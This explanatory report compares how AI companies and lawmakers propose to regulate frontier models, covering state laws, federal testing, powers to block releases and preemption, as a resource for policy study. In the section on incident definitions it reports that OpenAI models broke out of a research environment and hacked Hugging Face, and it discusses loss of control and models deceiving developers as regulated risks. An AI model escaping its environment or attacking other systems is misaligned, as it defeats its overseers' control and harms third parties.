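# What AI companies want from government: regulation, taxes, ties to the state and public ownership

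## Rules, taxes, income and control: the four powers at issue

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish proposals for how governments should treat them. The proposals cover safety rules, taxes, energy, military work and help for people who lose their jobs. A company's public positions on these matters make up its policy platform. OpenAI and Anthropic, two San Francisco companies, have published the most detailed platforms. Both make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

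The public can hold four powers over an AI company. It can make rules for the company, tax it, draw income from it as a shareholder, or make its decisions as a controlling owner. Debates about AI often treat these powers as one, usually calling them "public control" or "public ownership".

### The companies and their owners

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' return. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell its Class A shares on Nasdaq, and trading began on 19 November. A day later, its market value was $1.2 trillion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

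OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private, and Barmann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that it has put off its own listing, probably until 2027. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, remains tied to the business. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI developer, xAI, early in 2026 and went public in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Tangermann (2026) compared that valuation with Anthropic's in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*.

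Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, have traded on the stock market for years. Google makes the Gemini models and Meta makes the Llama models. Microsoft sells computing power and is a large investor in OpenAI. Nvidia designs the chips that many AI developers use to train their models, though Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself. Outside shareholders in a listed company do not always have much say in how it is run. Alphabet has a class of shares with no votes, and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares that carry ten votes each.

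Ownership outside the United States is more mixed. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a listed Chinese company. DeepSeek, also Chinese, grew out of a hedge fund, while France's Mistral raised private venture capital. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi.

### The testing centre and the three state laws

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US federal body that tests frontier models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its staff examine models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic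 and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The agreements do not give CAISI the power to stop a release.

Much of the binding law on frontier models comes from three states: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon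 of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

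The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office, charges the large developers for its running costs, and requires them to file a statement of who owns them.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its law, the duty that companies had resisted most. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Legislators in both those states had included outside evaluation in draft bills but removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Illinois penalties are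 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Sources conflict on the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents. CSIS lists a typical deadline of 15 days, while the bill as it left the state senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, set 72 hours.

It is uncertain how many companies these rules cover. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But developers seldom publish their training compute, so the true number is probably higher.

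### How much a company's statement binds it

A chief executive's essay is the easiest kind of company statement to abandon, because nobody can hold the company to it. It may still be the frankest account of what the company's leaders believe.

A policy paper publicly commits a company, but only until the next edition. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda, released on 3 June, that it expects its priorities "to continue to evolve". Anthropic has published four such documents in 2026, all collected on its *Policy* page: proposals for adapting institutions to fast AI progress, a framework for economic disruption, a framework for catastrophic risk, and two scenarios for competition with China.

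Draft legislation binds a company somewhat more than an essay about the importance of safety, because its specific wording makes gaps easier for other people to find. Anthropic came close to drafting legislation in 2025 with its Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which it offered to legislators as a template for disclosure rules. The think tank CSIS compared the framework with eight laws, bills and codes and found that it was the only one without security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. CSIS called the omission surprising.

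Support for a particular bill comes next. By then the company can no longer choose the wording, and it has to comply if the bill passes. OpenAI and Anthropic back all three state laws.

A company that signs a pledge promises something about its own conduct, so pledges rank higher on the scale in principle, but companies have a poor record of keeping them. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. A watchdog whose tracker CSIS cites later gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse.

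The last kind of evidence of what a company wants is its spending, which is revealing because the company cannot take the money back. Anthropic says it is putting $350 million into policy trials, government partnerships and outside research on AI's economic effects. Lobbying and election spending can reveal even more, especially when it conflicts with the company's published platform.

Law can upset this ranking. Under SB 53 a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework commits a violation, so a document that would otherwise be a policy paper carries a fine. A stock-market listing has a similar effect. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Tangermann reported, and securities law punishes misleading statements in a prospectus. (Companies also list every risk they can think of to protect themselves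 from lawsuits, so such a warning is weaker evidence of what they believe than it looks.)

### Each power without the others

The power to make rules lets the public say what a company must and must not do, and punish it if it disobeys. The power to tax lets the public take money under a law. Shareholders have two kinds of rights, which company law can separate. Income rights are the claim to dividends and gains in value, and control rights are the power to vote, appoint directors or veto decisions.

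If the US government had held 5 percent of Anthropic in non-voting shares, its stake would have been worth about $60 billion on 20 November at the market value Reuters gave, several billion less than the day before. The stake would have given the government a financial interest in every model Anthropic sold but no say over them. It would have produced cash only if the government sold shares or Anthropic's directors chose to pay a dividend. Tangermann put the company's loss for the previous year at $42 billion, and companies with losses that large rarely pay dividends.

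A country can charge sales tax on chatbot subscriptions without owning any of the company that sells them, but the tax gives it no say in how the chatbot behaves. Its parliament can raise the rate without asking the directors, whereas a shareholder without votes cannot make the company pay it more. A tax on profits would raise little from a company that is losing billions, but the company's shares can still gain value if investors expect profits later.

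A state can also stop a company's product without owning any of the company. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, citing export-control rules, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the grounds but switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The order in effect gave the government a veto over the two models, but no income, no seat on the board and no power to decide what Anthropic should build next.

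The reverse case is a firm that the state owns outright and no regulator checks. A ministry might hold all the shares, appoint the directors and decide which models to release, in a country whose safety law covers only private companies. The ministry would have both control and income, but if it released a dangerous model, nobody outside the ministry could fine the firm or stop it. American law already has a gap of this kind. The New York State Senate text applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, and defines persons as individuals, various kinds of company and "any other nongovernmental organization". A state agency that trained its own frontier model would seem to escape the act. The Illinois bill defines persons the same way. The New York text also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, by name.

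The demand for "public ownership" is ambiguous, since one person may want a yearly payment for every household and another may want citizens to decide whether a model goes on sale. The 5 percent stake without votes would go some way towards funding the payment but would give citizens no say in that decision.

The four powers are separate in law, but holding one can change how a government uses another. A treasury that counts on its AI shares rising in value has a reason to oppose a safety rule that would lower their price. A regulator that can block a release may also use that power to extract concessions that no statute mentions. A power can also be weaker than it looks on paper. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and less for the rest.

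### How company positions moved, 2023 to 2026

Most of what AI companies have asked of governments concerns rules, and the emphasis has shifted roughly once a year. In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, which would require developers to get a government's permission. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with binding duties. Much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Competition with China dominated 2025. The Trump administration organised its AI policy around winning a global race, and OpenAI used the same argument when it asked the White House for light federal rules. But Anthropic also published its transparency framework that year, and California enacted SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis described as taking "a very light-touch approach". In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published full policy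 platforms. OpenAI now supports the three state laws and wants Congress to build on them with a federal law that would displace state rules on the same risks. Anthropic argues that the industry should not govern the technology alone, and that developers of the most capable models should be required to test them and bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI's agenda is brief on the other three powers. It includes "tax modernization" and "public wealth funds" in a list of ideas for economic transition, and does not mention a public vote or veto inside the company.

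## Testing models and the power to stop a release

Rules for frontier models come in four strengths. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish how it tests its models and what the tests found. Audit rules also require an outsider to check the developer's work. Under mandatory testing, a government body examines a model before the public can use it. A blocking power, the strongest of the four, lets an official or a judge refuse the release.

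The California and New York laws stop at disclosure, and the Illinois law goes on to audits. CAISI's present tests are voluntary.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a federal law that would go further. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June, would require government testing but rules out a power to block releases. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which offers legislators several designs for a blocking power without choosing one. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to stop a release, as he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework.

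| Proposal | Disclosure | Outside audit | Government test before release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Required | Required every year | Required once CAISI has the capacity | Rejected |
| Anthropic's framework | Required, with a risk report every six months | Required, by independent evaluators | Possible later, alongside or instead of private evaluators | Several optional designs |
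| Amodei's essay | Taken as the starting point | Required | By an agency or by authorised private bodies | Required |

The four strengths do not always build on one another. A legislature that followed Anthropic's position could let an agency block releases while private evaluators did all the testing.

### OpenAI's blueprint

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would first test its own model for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for behaviour that escapes human control, and for progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. It would add safeguards and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It would also publish a safety framework and report on its models, leaving out trade secrets and security details. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they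 had followed the rules. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, but OpenAI leaves Congress to set the deadline, the fines and the size of model the law would cover.

Most of this repeats the three state laws, but the government test is new. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, competitive salaries and access to classified computers. Once CAISI could do the work, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, because CAISI's role, in OpenAI's words, is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would also publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

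The law would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same case to Congress that week, urging lawmakers not to require approval before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

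Khan (2026) gives the most detailed criticism, going through the blueprint provision by provision in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The commentary borrows OpenAI's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan argues that "mandatory" is closer to "advisory", because an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is in effect a government red team (specialists who attack a system to find its flaws) with a disclosure rule. The deadline weakens the requirement further, since the test binds developers least when CAISI is busiest. An early House draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, and Khan expects the shortage to be of expert staff, whom companies can pay more, rather than of computing power.

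OpenAI's deadline addresses a real worry that an agency could hold up a model for months by not finishing its tests. But Khan's alternative, an extension of limited length, would address it too, without rewarding developers for releasing models faster than CAISI can test them.

Khan also finds that much of the blueprint depends on things that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which is undefined. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled the definition of an incident that companies must report. CAISI would create the missing measurements with the developers, using data the developers supply. Khan thinks this is the most lasting way for industry to shape the regime, because whoever writes the benchmark decides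 what counts as dangerous. This prediction is based on incentives, not on what CAISI has done, but it is plausible while most of the people who know how to run such tests work for the companies.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic is more specific about who would have to comply. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so it would cover more models, but the financial thresholds would exempt smaller companies. Because a developer would need to meet only one of the financial thresholds, the rules would also cover a laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing.

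The duties cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI includes. Developers would publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it and certify every year that they had followed it. They would publish test results with each major release. Every six months, they would also publish a report on the overall risk from their models, including any used internally that are substantially riskier than those on sale.

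Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The definition covers theft of a model's weights, harm from one of the catastrophic risks, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk.

An incident in July exposed a gap in both companies' definitions. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's June text covers incidents with "deployed models", and these were in a research environment. Anthropic's text covers loss of control only if somebody is hurt. It is therefore not clear that either text would have required a report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from the same month, covers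 any loss of control. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), has since said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to notify the victims when a model breaks into someone else's systems during development or testing.

Anthropic would also require developers, within six months of the law's enactment, to start engaging independent evaluators regularly. An evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer. It would see the risk report without redactions, work with the most capable models and put questions to the staff. It would then publish a review that says whether it agrees with the developer about the level of risk. This goes deeper than OpenAI's yearly audit, which checks whether a company has followed the rules and its own framework. (OpenAI separately proposes periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has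 certified, but their findings would go to CAISI.)

Developers that skipped an evaluation, published no framework or failed to report an incident would pay fines that rise with repeat violations and the company's global revenue. The state laws instead cap fines at fixed sums.

Up to this point Anthropic recommends. On blocking it switches to a list of "possible approaches". An agency could review the published documents and look for any of four violations:

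- The developer did not complete or publish the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent overreach, legislators could make the agency go to court for every remedy, bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk, or require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a fast route to judicial review. Anthropic says legislators could combine these options and start with a lighter version.

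### Where Amodei's essay is firmer

Amodei has fewer reservations. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies build them badly. He proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He writes that models should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should ensure a release is "blocked or reversed" if a model fails. The framework defers this power, saying that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models.

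The gap is wider than the wording suggests, because a legislature could adopt every option on Anthropic's list and still not have an FAA for AI. An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer can release a model without prior approval. It publishes its test results at release, the agency reviews them afterwards, and the ordinary ban applies to the developer's next models. Anthropic also takes the firmer position in the document that binds it less.

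The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and it grounded the aircraft in March 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people. The episode shows why a regulator needs the power to reverse a release, and what can happen when it relies on checks by people the manufacturer pays. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because aviation inspectors know far more about how aircraft fail than anyone yet knows about how AI systems fail.

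Amodei himself thinks the comparison may not last. He writes that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules than the ones he proposes.

### A dangerous model under both proposals

A developer might be ready to sell a model when an evaluator finds that the model can guide a person with modest training through much of the work of making a biological weapon. The developer's filters might stop most such requests but still let too many through.

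Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI evaluates the model, so the government learns of any danger before the public can use the model. CAISI tells the developer what it found and recommends changes, but the developer decides whether to release the model. If it goes ahead, it must publish CAISI's findings and how it responded to them, though OpenAI does not say whether it must do so before the release. Because the recommendations are not binding, the developer has no order to appeal.

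The developer could still face legal consequences after release. The law would require "appropriate safeguards", and a court might later find that these filters were not appropriate. Victims could also sue. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using models that have not undergone a safety evaluation, but the ban as worded would not cover a model that was evaluated and did badly. If CAISI had run out of time, the developer could have released the model before the evaluation was finished.

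Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator is probably a private organisation that the developer has engaged. It publishes its review without confidential details, so the public and the agency learn its conclusions. The agency's powers depend on which options the legislature chose. In the lightest version, the agency can punish a developer for skipping the evaluation or lying about it, but not for selling a model that did badly, so the developer decides whether to sell the model, as it would under OpenAI's blueprint.

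In the fuller version, the finding itself counts as a violation once the model is in use. The agency can fine the developer, hold back its next models or, in cases it considers extreme, restrict this one. If the legislature has also chosen court enforcement, a judge decides. In an emergency, the agency can get a temporary restriction, which lapses unless a court upholds it. The developer can challenge any of these remedies.

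The agency might be unable to block a model that its own scientists thought dangerous if the evaluator had cleared it. If the legislature had forbidden the agency to act on its own view of the risk, the agency would have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified, was rushed or had a conflict of interest. Anthropic also describes an appeal for developers, but none for citizens who think the agency is too lenient.

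### The argument for a blocking power

Amodei never sets his argument out in steps, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Some model, now or soon, could help to kill a very large number of people.
2. Fines and lawsuits after the event come too late.
3. Tests before release can identify such a model.
4. A developer that is free to decide will sometimes release it anyway.
5. A power to block would prevent more harm than its errors and abuses would cause.

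Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, as evidence of the danger. He says only that he believes biological risks "may soon follow", so the example above is still a forecast by his own account.

The strongest of the five claims is that penalties come too late. Khan argues against OpenAI that liability cannot undo a biological or nuclear catastrophe, and that disclosure does not stop a release that an evaluator has warned about. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible harm grows.

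It is much less certain that tests can identify the dangerous models. Khan reports that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and biological capabilities, and no accepted measure of loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic concedes that testing models is a young field. If the power to block a release should cover only risks that tests can measure, it should not yet cover all four of Anthropic's risks.

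OpenAI can point to some restraint. Kahn reports that it paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that in August it still had some of its largest training runs on hold. But those pauses came only after an attack, and it would take only one company giving way once for a model known to be dangerous to be released. Lehane grants as much when he writes that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough".

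Most of the dispute is about whether a power to block releases would prevent more harm than it would cause.

### Four objections

Amodei acknowledges that regulators may not know enough to use the power well, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to settle complicated trade-offs. He says Anthropic has had a version of this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He expects that if a company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, those that hardly matter could take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. This is why Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2025.

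He replies that the risks are now clear enough to regulate, provided the power covers only the four named ones. Anthropic's option of tying the agency to the evaluators' findings also reduces what officials need to know, but it hands the hard judgement to evaluators, who are themselves scarce and still learning. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require even more knowledge. It treats a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can make that calculation for a model that has not yet been released. Whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe is at least a narrower question.

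People who otherwise disagree about regulation worry that an administration could hold up a company it disliked and approve a friendly one with little scrutiny. Anthropic's proposed equal-treatment rule and fast appeals would help a company that was held up, though even a quick court case could use up much of the time in which its new model has an edge over rivals. They would do little about favouritism, since a favoured company will not appeal. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who prefers OpenAI's approach for this reason. Ball argues that the way to keep testing from turning into a licensing system is to have a civilian agency do it, mostly without classified methods.

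Yet the government could still block a release even if a testing law didn't give it that power. If a test comes back "flashing red", thezvi expects the executive and the security agencies to act whether or not Congress has authorised them to, and the big developers to go along. The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June suggests this is right. Congress may in practice be choosing between a blocking power with written limits and one without them, which is a better argument for Anthropic's position than the comparison with aircraft.

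A third problem is what Anthropic calls evaluator shopping, in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund could pay them. But the basic duty is only to engage at least one qualified evaluator, which leaves the choice with the developer. OpenAI's blueprint is stronger on this point because developers could not choose an alternative to CAISI. Its yearly audits have the usual weakness, since companies would hire and pay their own auditors. Khan suggests a simpler remedy. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of building a private industry to do them. The House bill keeps private assessors but discourages leniency, because an assessor could lose its licence if models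 it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

The last objection is that safety rules protect the companies that already lead. David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it frightens the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He says Amodei considers AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". He calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long queues for approval. He also expects the rules to put the US at a disadvantage against China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints.

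In an August post described by Kahn, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. It does this by exempting developers below a certain revenue or level of spending. The thresholds in the framework support his claim about small companies, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. Khan's doubt about OpenAI's plan is that audits and tests can become a costly barrier for a challenger just as it is about to reach the frontier. That concern is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI has not said what the threshold would be or who would pay.

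Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, adds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that rules and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. On China, he replies that Beijing already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Labelling rules do not delay a release, so this does little to weaken Sacks's point.

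The risk of a queue depends on how the system is designed. A regulator that must approve every model, as the FAA approves aircraft, could certainly create one. OpenAI's deadline rules out an open-ended wait. Anthropic's framework has no approval queue, because a developer needs permission to release a model only if the agency has already found a violation. Sacks's objection is therefore a good argument against Amodei's essay, but a weak one against the framework Anthropic drafted.

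### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed more than OpenAI asked for. A House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In the Senate, negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have worked on a draft that would let the government block models it judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over how much power the government would have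 and who would run the tests.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would require yearly compliance audits of developers that, over three years, had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Licensed organisations would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The U.S. House text would let officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic expects that they will need to be lowered, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

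OpenAI's position has softened since June. It now backs the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has supported mandatory outside assessment in a federal bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, though that does not mean it endorses the clause on blocking. Lehane called that month for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop", but named no official who could enforce them. He also wrote that OpenAI expects to support bills that "materially" raise the safety bar, even if it would have designed them differently. OpenAI may therefore accept a blocking power that it has not asked for.

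AI bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January.

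## Federal law over state law, and the case for fewer rules

Most of the federal bills would remove rules as well as add them. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, Stan reports. That is much of a federal law's appeal to companies, which would accept duties from Congress but no longer have to follow rules on the same matters from California, New York, Illinois and any states that legislate later.

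### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can specify which state laws it is displacing. If it doesn't, a court can still set aside a state law if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve, or if federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave no room for state law. A president cannot displace state law by executive order alone.

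Congress has several designs to choose from. Suppose it required AI developers to publish a safety framework but not to hire auditors. What happened to the Illinois audit rule would depend on the design:

- A federal minimum lets states add stricter rules, so Illinois could keep its audits. The federal minimum wage works this way.
- A federal maximum forbids states to ask for more, so the audits would go.
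- A moratorium stops states from regulating for a period of years, whether or not Congress has passed rules of its own. The audits would go even if no federal duty replaced them.
- Displacement limited to named functions removes only state rules on the tasks that Congress lists. The audits would go only if auditing were on the list.

As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, Congress has faced this choice many times in the past century, with technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food. It has not always chosen the same way. Federal regulators alone set radiation-safety rules for nuclear plants, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that California could still refuse new plants on economic grounds. For genetically modified food, Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016 that overrode a stricter Vermont law.

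### The clauses compared

In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted it down 99–1, as Andy Jung of the group TechFreedom recounts in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. The defeat led to what the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) calls a "deviously simple" consensus that there should be no preemption without a national framework to replace the state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept this, but they disagree about how strong the federal law must be and how much state law it should displace.

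| Text | When state law gives way | Which state laws | What states keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz's moratorium (2025) | At once, for ten years | Laws aimed at AI | General laws that also cover AI |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Youth protection, electricity, the environment, AI education |
| Anthropic's framework | Only if federal law matches the strongest measures Anthropic proposes | Laws on functions that Congress expressly takes over | Everything else, including lawsuits under state law |
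| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | On enactment, for three years | Laws aimed at developing AI models | General laws and rules on how people offer and use AI |

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which the states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urges states to pass laws that mirror one another in the meantime, so that they form a national standard in practice. He warns them against "policy creep" and says they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. But Illinois departed from the California and New York laws by adding the audits that both states had dropped, and Lehane now lists audits among the essential elements. If Illinois had followed his advice, the common rules would not include them.

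Anthropic sets a much higher bar, saying Congress should leave state law alone unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in its framework. OpenAI's blueprint would probably fail that test because, for example, it leaves the penalties open, while Anthropic wants fines that rise with global revenue. It is less clear whether the test requires a power to block releases, because Anthropic offers that power as a set of options and doesn't say whether options count as measures it proposes.

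The two companies also differ on which state laws federal law should override. OpenAI defines those laws by the risk they address, while Anthropic defines them by their function. For example, a state might give victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack a new right to sue the developer. OpenAI's blueprint includes cyberattacks among its frontier risks, so a court could read OpenAI's clause as cancelling that right, even though OpenAI says that liability law should not offer "blanket safe harbors". The right would survive under Anthropic's clause, which requires courts to resolve any ambiguity in the state's favour and gives a developer no immunity or presumption of proper conduct for obeying every federal rule.

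That last point could be the most important in either text. If complying with federal rules protects a company from lawsuits, weak federal rules are worse for victims than none. OpenAI rules out only blanket protection, which leaves room for partial protection.

The House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it displaced too much state law. The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising part of it into the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the preemption enough to win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to Capitol Releases. The bill now sets a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting, which brings it closer to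 Anthropic's idea of named functions. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects that the bill displaces state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

Google asked the White House in March 2025 for a federal law that would displace state rules on frontier models. Its current plan, set out in the June 2026 white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, centres on a new "frontier AI regulatory organization" that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, says the organisation could set safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits". For widely used AI products, Google proposes adapting existing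 laws.

The white paper's precedents for this body differ in how much power they have. American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel them. Power companies must obey the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Doctors need not join the American Medical Association, and it cannot stop them from practising. With voluntary audits, Google's organisation would be more like the medical association than the stockbrokers' regulator. Google also cites state bar associations, an odd precedent for a company that wants uniform rules, because lawyers answer to a different one in each state.

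Less than three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further and proposed a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He published the proposal as a personal manifesto, so it does not commit Google. Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it, and Nadella called it "important", according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Praising a rival's essay commits a company to very little. Microsoft made a more demanding proposal in 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

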